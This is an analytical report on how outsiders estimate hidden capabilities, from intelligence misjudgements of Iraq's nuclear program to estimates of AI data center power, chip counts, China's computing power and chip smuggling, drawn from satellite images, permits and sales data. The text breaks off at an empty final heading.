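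Governments missed most of Iraq's secret nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War. According to the US Air Force's survey of the war, the American target list had two nuclear sites when the bombing began, and United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty. The main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, had no security fence of its own, and buried cables supplied its power. The International Atomic Energy Agency had regularly inspected declared material at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear center, without discovering the secret work in other buildings there. Governments learned of the calutrons only after the war, from a defector and from inspectors who photographed trucks carrying the magnets away.

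The best outside analysts also missed Iraq's largest enrichment effort, which used calutrons. In March 1991 David Albright, who co-wrote the Princeton estimates, and the journalist Mark Hibbs argued in *Hyping the Iraqi Bomb*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that US officials were exaggerating the danger and that Iraq was many years from a weapon. Their evidence was largely Iraq's attempts to buy centrifuge parts abroad. This was sound evidence about centrifuges, but Iraq could make much of the calutron equipment at home. They were right that Iraq didn't have a bomb and had not produced the material for one.

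### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Eleven years later, US intelligence overestimated Iraq's program instead. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the US agencies' joint assessment, concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. The main evidence was an order for high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the 81-millimeter tubes fitted an Iraqi artillery rocket of the same diameter, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear conclusion. The British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

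Outside analysts were divided. Albright, who by then ran the Institute for Science and International Security, publicly questioned the tube evidence in September 2002 and reported that government experts disagreed about it. He didn't claim that Iraq had no nuclear program. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London judged that Iraq was years from producing its own fissile material but could build a bomb within months if it obtained some abroad. That was more cautious than the official claims, though the institute still assumed that Iraq wanted a bomb and still knew how to build one. None of these analysts had the evidence to say that Iraq's nuclear program was gone.

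The most accurate assessment came from inspectors who had access to Iraq. They returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. He also said that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and that there was no sign of a concerted effort to restart it.

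Analysts' failure to detect the extent of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 helps explain why they later wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted it. After 1991 they had good reason to think a hidden program more likely and to distrust searches that found nothing. This made them more likely to treat ambiguous evidence, such as tubes that could be used for rockets or centrifuges, as confirmation. Satellite images couldn't correct the mistake, because a workshop that makes rockets looks much like one that makes centrifuge parts.

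### The limits of the record

Nearly all the small errors in the table are for the United States, the country that has published the most. The errors for the United States fell as it published more, from 11 percent in 1984 to between 1 and 3 percent after 2010. By then analysts could start from an official total and only had to estimate the changes since. They have no official total for North Korea, so the small US errors don't show how accurate the North Korean estimates are.

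The most secretive states have released almost no figures to compare with the estimates. Britain and France have occasionally released single figures, but no yearly history. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have released nothing that could be used to check estimates of their warheads. Better information about a secretive state has appeared in only two cases, Soviet warheads and Iraq's enrichment program. In both, the usual estimates had been wrong by far more than the ranges analysts normally give, though two cases are too few to calculate a typical error.

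Governments were not consistently more accurate than outsiders in these cases. Both missed Iraq's calutrons. Academic seismologists' estimates of Soviet test yields were closer than the official ones, and the public skeptics were right about the aluminum tubes, although they drew on doubts inside the government. Official estimates should be better on questions where secret sources matter most, such as how many missiles are in China's silos, but governments release the least evidence for those estimates.

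## Estimating the computing power of AI data centers

An AI data center turns almost all its electricity into heat, and much of its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Analysts can therefore learn more from satellite images of a data center than from images of a centrifuge hall like the one at Kangson, which gives off little heat. They identify the cooling units, calculate how much power the computers inside could draw, and estimate how many chips that power could run.

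Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes estimates of data centers' computing power and explains how it makes them. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 sites in the United States. By late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 sites, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power (computing equipment only). The research firm SemiAnalysis also works from satellite images, but it sells its model to companies, so the public can't check it.

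### Recognizing a data center

From above, a large data center looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes the two by the equipment outside. An AI data center has cooling units on or around the building, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top. It also has rows of backup generators, which are rectangular too but have exhaust stacks instead of fans. A substation stands nearby, and in the United States it is typically a gray slab covered with electrical equipment. The Federation of American Scientists notes that in hot, dry countries the substation may be indoors. It adds that a building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

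Epoch usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or another database, and then uses images to find the exact location. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts scanned images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The federation doubts that analysts could find such sites without knowing where to look. The Mississippi search is consistent with this, since the analysts already knew the county.

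In the United States, permits often provide details that the images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the permit documents give the number of generators and the power of each. Some also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, but backup capacity at the largest AI data centers is increasingly well below peak demand.

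### From fans to electrical power

Cooling towers release heat by evaporating water and have a few fans, each several meters across. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans, which an analyst can count only in images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters or better. Epoch collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans.

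If *N* is the number of units, *C* the capacity of each and *k* the cooling overhead, the IT power is

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{N\,C}{k}$$

The overhead is needed because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the power capacity of the whole facility, Epoch multiplies by the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity:

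$$P_{\text{total}} = P_{\text{IT}} \times \text{peak PUE}$$

Companies report PUE as an average over a period such as a year. Google's was 1.09 in 2025. The peak value is higher because cooling takes the most power on hot days. Unless it has better information, Epoch assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is the best-documented example. Beside one building, an aerial image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model gives them a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit document states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts, so the permit implies

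$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ watts} \approx 211.7 \text{ megawatts}$$

The two figures for cooling capacity differ by less than 1 percent, but converting cooling capacity to IT power is much less certain. Cooling capacity must lie between IT power and total facility power, so the overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 megawatts for each building. Neither the entry nor Epoch's methodology explains the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or towers large enough for the hottest days, and Epoch may have given more weight to other evidence. An analyst who counted the fans correctly and then applied the formula would get more than twice Epoch's figure for IT power.

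### From power to chips

The next step is to identify the chips in the data center. Epoch occasionally knows the type from a company's statements. Otherwise it infers the type from the site's owner and opening date, using its estimates of who bought which chips and assuming that a chip enters service about three months after its sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own AI chips, the TPU v6e and the TPU v7.

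A server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment, so the chips receive only part of the IT power. If *p* is the rated power of one chip, *s* the ratio of server power to chip power, and *o* the ratio of IT power to server power, the number of chips is

$$n = \frac{P_{\text{IT}}}{p\,s\,o}$$

Epoch sets *o* at 1.14. For Nvidia chips it calculates *s* from data sheets, and for other chips it uses 1.74 for *s* and *o* combined.

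To compare different chips, it multiplies the number of chips by *f*, the peak rate of each in operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and divides by the rate of an H100:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{n\,f}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

Epoch bases its estimates on 8-bit numbers because it believes most frontier training runs now use them. The rate of about 10^15 operations per second given earlier is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. Chip makers often advertise double the 8-bit rate, but that figure applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero, so Epoch halves it.

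The third building at Omaha, which Epoch thinks opened around the end of June 2026, provides an example of the full calculation. Dividing its 79 megawatts by 1.74 leaves about 45 megawatts for the chips. Google publishes the speed of the TPU v6e but not its power, so this estimate assumes 400 watts per chip, which implies about 113,000 chips. Each performs about 1.84 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, or 0.93 times the rate of an H100, so the building has about 105,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's figure is 111,000. The agreement depends on the assumed 400 watts, and at 500 watts the estimate would be 84,000.

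Epoch gives all five buildings it expects at Omaha the same IT power, but the estimated computing capacity rises tenfold from the first to the last:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
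| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,100 |

Even if analysts could determine a building's power exactly from an image, they would therefore still need to know which chips it held to work out its computing capacity. The last two rows are especially uncertain because both building sites were still empty cleared land in May 2026, and the figures assume chips that Google hasn't yet installed there.

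### How large the errors are

Epoch has checked its estimates of cooling capacity against the true values in only two cases, and both estimates were close to perfect. At other sites, it compared the model's results with reference values, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips, and the results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference. The model is somewhat less accurate than this range suggests, because its errors were larger before Epoch adjusted it in light of the reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, though Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

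Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts. A wrong guess about the chips would add to this error.

Independent sources can narrow the range. At Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, Epoch found six sources for one building's total facility power. Some were direct reports, and others came from Epoch's cooling and chip models. The values ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147 as the most trustworthy. The highest value is 37 percent above the lowest, which is good agreement for this kind of work, but the six sources may not be independent. Crusoe, the developer, published information on the site's power and number of chips in the same 2024 report, so any estimates based on those two figures share an origin.

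The worst error Epoch describes came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove far more heat per fan, and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that inflated a result by 50% might have looked plausible.

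Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch's cooling model does not cover them, so estimates have to come from permits, company statements and chip numbers. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

Opening dates are also hard to predict. In November 2025 Epoch expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt of total facility power by July 2026. According to its figures a year later, three had reached about one gigawatt or more: Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, Stargate Abilene, and xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, Georgia, had 636 megawatts of IT power, and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio had less than 473. Both would fall short of one gigawatt even with 50 percent added for cooling and other overheads.

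### Checking what companies claim

Construction is easier to judge than computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists used images to check announcements by Khazna, the developer of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna said it had broken ground on the data center, which would have 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and begin operating by the third quarter of 2025. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and disturbed earth, confirming that Khazna had broken ground.

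On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and bare ground was still visible at the eastern end. Eighteen days was little time to do the rest, and later images cast more doubt on the claim. Workers were still covering the foundation with what looked like concrete in late May and June, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the company also changed its own schedule, saying in April that it would finish the first phase in December 2026. The images are fairly conclusive evidence against the announced pace of construction, but they don't show whether the site will have 100 megawatts or what chips it will hold.

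The federation also examined the power supply at xAI's first Colossus site, which is also in Memphis. An image from October 2025 shows three substations. The local utility had already published capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts for two of them. The third was about as large as the 150-megawatt substation, so the federation inferred that it had the same capacity. The utility's announcements confirm this. In May 2025 it was supplying 150 megawatts from the first two substations combined and building the third to supply 150 more. The utility had announced this plan months before the satellite took the image, so the estimate was not a blind test. Epoch estimated roughly 200 to 500 megawatts from the cooling equipment, a range that includes the published total of 300 but is too wide to confirm it.

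xAI also installed gas turbines to generate its own electricity. Aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, showed 35 of them in the spring of 2025. According to the federation, xAI had permits for only 15 temporary turbines, and the other 20 were a clear violation. It reports that the company began dismantling the extra ones after public complaints and received approval for 15 permanent turbines by July. A satellite image from October showed 12.

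The number of turbines is well established, but the permit history is less clear than in the federation's account. Opponents of the project said xAI had no air permit for any of the turbines before July 2025, while its defenders said temporary turbines didn't need one during their first year. A photograph can't show which rule applied or how many hours each turbine ran, and those hours affect the pollution more than the number of turbines does.

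### Horinger: a site with few public permits

Permits make American data centers unusually easy to study. Epoch AI had to rely much more on images for Huawei's data center at Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. Epoch's entry for Omaha lists regulatory filings among the evidence, while *Huawei Horinger* lists company disclosures, satellite images and models, along with one local government announcement about the completion of a building.

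Huawei began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Epoch excluded the northern zone because its cooling equipment wasn't dense enough for AI chips. In the other two, it looked for signs that each building had started operating. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves a colored smear in the image. Epoch saw such smears at the first building in June 2025. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above some of that building's cooling towers but not above those of a second building, which still had a crane over it. Epoch therefore counted the second building only from May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside, and a third from August.

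Epoch estimates that these three buildings have 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2026 it published a report by Ben Cottier on the site. According to *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article in the Spanish technology publication Xataka, the report puts the capacity of four buildings, including one not yet in operation, at 286 megawatts. Epoch cross-checked this against the substation, which gave 304 megawatts (6 percent higher), and the backup generators, which gave 230 (20 percent lower). The three figures agree about as well as the sources for Abilene.

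Epoch's entry lists the same four buildings at only 216 megawatts once the fourth opens. Almost all of the difference from 286 megawatts comes from an occupancy factor. Officials report that about 76 percent of the racks in the Horinger development zone are in use, and 76 percent of 286 is 217. But the zone contains many data centers, and Huawei's could be fuller or emptier than average. If all of Huawei's racks were in use, the estimate for the three working buildings would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100-equivalents. If only half were, it would fall to about 53,000. Images taken after the roof went on can't show how many racks are in use.

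Epoch used Huawei's sales to infer which chips the site holds, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. It estimates that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 76 percent of an H100's performance (the same figure as the occupancy rate, by coincidence), so the 910Cs account for about 80,000 of the site's 81,000 H100-equivalents.

An official figure allows a rough check of Epoch's estimate. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los centros de datos* (2026), a news agency report in a Paraguayan newspaper, says that the zone has 150,000 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), of which 146,000 are mainly for AI. Epoch's estimate for Huawei alone is 160,000 petaflops at 8 bits, more than the official total for every data center in the zone. The officials may have counted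 operations on 16-bit numbers, which AI chips typically process half as fast. In that case Huawei would have about 80,000 petaflops, or 55 percent of the AI total, which is plausible for the zone's largest AI site but doesn't confirm the estimate precisely. Without knowing which number format the officials used, we can't use their total to verify Epoch's estimate to better than a factor of two.

Cottier's report compares Horinger with Colossus 2, which has the most computing capacity of any site Epoch covers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, Horinger has 7 percent of that capacity. It has 18 percent of Colossus 2's IT power (170 megawatts against 946), so Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. Xataka reports that SemiAnalysis found the same ratio between Nvidia's latest chips and China's, and takes this as evidence that China is short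 of advanced chips rather than electricity. The inference is reasonable, but the 7 percent depends on estimates of the site's chips and occupancy as well as on the images.

### What images don't reveal

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing resources behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. The federation says their main reason was that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from an image. It agrees that images can't show chips or other indoor equipment, but replies that analysts can use images to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity. The federation's analyst had contributed to Epoch's database, so the reply is not a neutral assessment of the method, but the Ajman case supports its claim about construction.

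Heim and Pilz are right about the limits of what images alone can establish about chips. Epoch itself takes the chip type from sales data and company statements. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an early note on Colossus 2 in which Epoch concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running. The images showed turbines that looked connected, with little construction around them. Epoch took the number of chips from Musk's posts on social media.

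Even a public statement like this can be ambiguous. Strictly, a GB200 is a unit containing two B200 chips, but Epoch has found that people in the industry usually mean single chips when they give such numbers. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 at 8 bits, so 110,000 single chips would be about 280,000 H100-equivalents and 110,000 pairs about 560,000. That difference is larger than the error Epoch expects in its estimates of power. Epoch also risks circular reasoning, because it derives xAI's total chip holdings from its analysis of xAI's data centers. To avoid this, it uses only the parts of its chip ownership data that don't depend on the sites it is estimating.

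Heim and Pilz wrote about power consumption, while the cooling model estimates capacity. Epoch says average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Images can show that fans are turning but not how fast, so they are better for telling a running site from an idle one than a busy site from a half-busy one. Thermal images might help show how busy a site is. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite that records heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, fine enough to separate a data hall from its chillers. The federation suggests further research on thermal imaging, but nobody has yet shown that it can measure a data center's load.

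Chips can also sit idle in a working building. The Chinese technology company Tencent estimated that computing centers in China use on average less than 30 percent of their AI chips' capacity, according to ABC Color. If that applied to Huawei's Horinger site, its 81,000 H100-equivalents would do less work than 25,000 fully used H100s, but no such figure exists for the site.

The owner of a data center often rents it to someone else, and the contract is usually secret. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the current name of xAI, as the owner of the first Colossus, but names its rival Anthropic as the user. It marks Google DeepMind as a speculative user of the Omaha site, even though Google owns it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Heim and two colleagues, cautions that a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it either, because customers can reach many of these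 machines through cloud services. Officials at Horinger say more than 80 percent of the zone's computing capacity serves Beijing, 400 kilometers away.

Images show even less about what the chips are doing. An operator can use the same chips and cooling towers to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Power demand might give some indication, because the thousands of chips in a large training run tend to start and stop calculating together, which makes the site's demand swing within seconds. A utility could record those swings, but a satellite that passes overhead once a day would miss them.

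## Counting AI chips and looking for undisclosed computing power

Images of a data center rarely show which chips are inside. Chip sellers' financial accounts provide better evidence, as do customs records and court cases. Analysts use these records to count chips by seller, owner and country, including chips in buildings they have not located.

For a country, the count is a material balance, like the ones for plutonium and uranium. If *P* is the number of chips the country has produced, *I* its legal imports, *S* the chips smuggled in, *X* its exports and *R* the chips that have failed or gone out of use, the number it holds is

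$$C = P + I + S - X - R$$

Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, but Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. Most counts still leave out chips no longer in use (*R*), which matters little so far because chips sold in 2025 made up about half of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. A company can also rent chips in another country, so it may use more computing power than the balance suggests.

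### From revenue to chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue from computing products every quarter but only occasionally says how many chips it has sold. If *V* is that revenue, *q* the share that comes from one type of chip and *p* the average price, the number sold is

$$N = \frac{qV}{p}$$

Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI attributes roughly 80 percent of that revenue to the H100 and the similar H200, at an average price of about $28,200, which gives 2.9 million chips. Epoch's full model, which works quarter by quarter, gives about 2.7 million for calendar 2024. The price is the weakest input, and raising it from $25,000 to $32,000 lowers the simpler estimate from 3.3 million to 2.6 million. Epoch uses Monte Carlo simulation to get an error range, repeating the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

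A statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allows a partial check of Epoch's model. Huang said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total number of chips is only 2 percent below Huang's, but its estimate of computing power is about 7 percent too low, because a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. The check is not fully independent, because Epoch raised the Hopper prices in its model partly to fit Huang's statement.

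Google doesn't sell most of its chips, so Epoch works out roughly how many there are from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and an estimated price per chip. To get that price, Epoch estimates what each chip costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60 percent of the price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Outside estimates of the price of Google's TPU v7 range from $8,000 to $13,000, and the lower price implies about 60 percent more chips than the higher one for the same revenue.

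The largest known error was in an estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of them, and a month later Amazon announced 1.4 million. Epoch had estimated that two large sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1 million chips, and scaled that up to cover the rest of the company. Its total implied that the two sites held 40 percent of Amazon's chips. If its estimate for the sites was right, Amazon's figure means they held over 70 percent. Amazon's figure was near the bottom of the range of 1.3 to 2.7 million that Epoch had given for a model based on the same evidence.

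### Who owns them

Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among customers by starting with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest cloud customers provide about half of its data center revenue. It splits that half using financial analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. For 2025, it attributes 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, about 13 percent to Meta, and about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 these four companies and Oracle owned 71 percent of the computing power it tracked, including the chips that Amazon and Google design themselves.

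CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, discloses enough for a more direct calculation:

| End of year | Power capacity | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70 MW | 53,000 |
| 2024 | 360 MW | 250,000 |
| 2025 | 850 MW | about 497,000 (estimate) |

During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity is IT power and that almost all the new chips were H100s and H200s. For 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which grew by 490 megawatts. That would supply 333,000 H100s, or 217,000 of the Blackwells that use the most power, at 2,258 watts each. Epoch assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, with a delay for installation, and estimated that it added about 247,000 chips.

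The installed fleet totals 781,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 758,000 to 805,000. As a check, Epoch calculated that the fleet would earn $4.93 billion at assumed rental prices of $2 an hour for a Hopper chip and $3 for a Blackwell. That is close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. A second check applied the ratio of computing power to electricity at Stargate Abilene and gave 734,000 H100-equivalents. This is only 6 percent lower but falls outside the stated range, which covers just three sources of error and is probably too narrow.

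Epoch then adds chips that CoreWeave had bought but not installed, for a total of about 520,000. Its text says it added 79,000 chips, which would bring the total to 576,000. The 79,000 seems to include all deliveries for the next quarter, but Epoch meant to count only about 40 percent of them.

### How much computing power China has

China is much harder. Since October 2022 the United States has banned exports of the most advanced AI chips there, so a large part of the supply is secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source it could identify and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch has published estimates of most of the same components, for the end of 2025:

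| Source of computing power | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 400,000 (Nvidia only) |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 745,000 (Huawei and Cambricon) |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| **Inside China** | **1.8 million** | **1.8 million** |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | not counted |

*H100-equivalents. The Epoch total is a sum of its separate estimates.*

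The two estimates differ by a million because ChinaTalk counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. Renting is generally legal under US rules. ChinaTalk calls this part of its estimate "the mother of all uncertainties" and gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Whether to include rented chips depends on the question, because chips in Malaysia add to what a Chinese company can train today, but the United States could cut off access to them.

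The match inside China is partly luck, because Epoch's higher figure for smuggling offsets ChinaTalk's wider coverage of small Chinese chip makers. The estimates also share data, since ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures and most of its import figures from Epoch. A second ChinaTalk estimate provides better support. It worked backwards from the computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also came to about 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only after finishing, but both estimates had such wide error ranges that they would often have disagreed even if both methods were sound.

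A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. As with the official total for Horinger, the number of chips this implies depends on the number format. At 16 bits it is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to both estimates for chips inside China, but at 8 bits it is about 800,000. Officials may also have left out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, based on customs records, that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China.

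All these figures use peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide for some chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export rules, and its arithmetic speed is about 15 percent of an H200's. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted sales in April 2025, and they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk argues that it may be better than an H100 at running trained models. Peak speed overstates the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has about 76 percent of an H100's speed on paper. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that it delivered 60 percent in practice.

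### Huawei and the memory shortage

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 vary by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department said 200,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, used 400,000 as its middle case and treated 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, but Epoch AI's best estimate is 800,000. For 2024, the Epoch newsletter *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, a number Epoch has since revised to about 400,000.

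Some of the disagreement comes from confusing chips with dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs for 2025, which would need

$$152{,}000 + 2 \times 653{,}000 \approx 1.46 \text{ million dies}$$

McGuire quotes SemiAnalysis as estimating almost the same number of dies, up to 1.5 million, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how many of those dies Huawei could turn into working chips.

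The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many Ascend chips can be made. This memory comes in stacks of chips that sit beside the die and feed it data, and without it a fast chip is idle much of the time. The United States restricted exports of the memory to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips according to Epoch AI. The lower estimates probably leave out some or all of that stockpile. Epoch suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China.

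For 2026 Epoch AI estimates output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Memory source | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Further smuggled memory | 80,000 |
| **Total** | **1,500,000** |

This matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The match gives the estimate only limited support, because half the total comes from another press report of Huawei's plans. The comparison with Nvidia is more reliable. Epoch converts Huawei's output to 880,000 H100-equivalents and expects Nvidia to ship 23 million. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as estimated, it would reach less than 8 percent of Nvidia's output. McGuire uses lower numbers and reaches the same conclusion.

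### Estimating smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it lists chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted to China, about 280,000 H100-equivalents in total. Two cases account for nearly 90% of these. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, and explicitly say that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could be in China, in storage or somewhere the inventory didn't cover.

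To get from known cases to a total, analysts have to guess how many cases they know about. If *A* is the alleged amount, *r* the share that really reached China and *d* the share of smuggling that becomes public, the total is

$$S = \frac{A\,r}{d}$$

If half of the 280,000 reached China and a quarter of smuggling is detected (*d* = 25 percent), the total is 560,000, close to the median of 530,000 that Epoch gets from this method. The total rises to 1.4 million if *d* is 10 percent and falls to 175,000 if *d* is 80 percent. Epoch took its central value for *d* from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught at a similar rate.

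In China, where reselling the chips is legal, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by their yearly sales, a method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers operated in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for companies that smuggle chips for their own use. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

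Epoch then averages random draws from the two models and gets an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is narrower than either model's own range, but the true uncertainty is probably wider, because both models rely on journalists and include several of the same cases, so their errors aren't independent.

ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents is lower mainly because it made different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2025, ChinaTalk estimated 216,000 chips and Epoch 280,000. Epoch also thought more of them were Blackwells, so the gap in computing power is larger, with ChinaTalk at 312,000 H100-equivalents and Epoch at 480,000. For 2024, ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips and counted each one as an H100. In the CNAS model, about a third of those chips were older and slower, and Epoch's conversion gives 103,000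 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate by 30 percent, from 240,000 H100-equivalents, after news of the Supermicro case, so another large case could change these numbers again.

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on reporters finding smugglers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $40,000 per chip, the difference would pay for 80,000 Blackwells, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way. The comparison covers only one route and only goods declared on arrival.

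### What could the unmapped sites hide?

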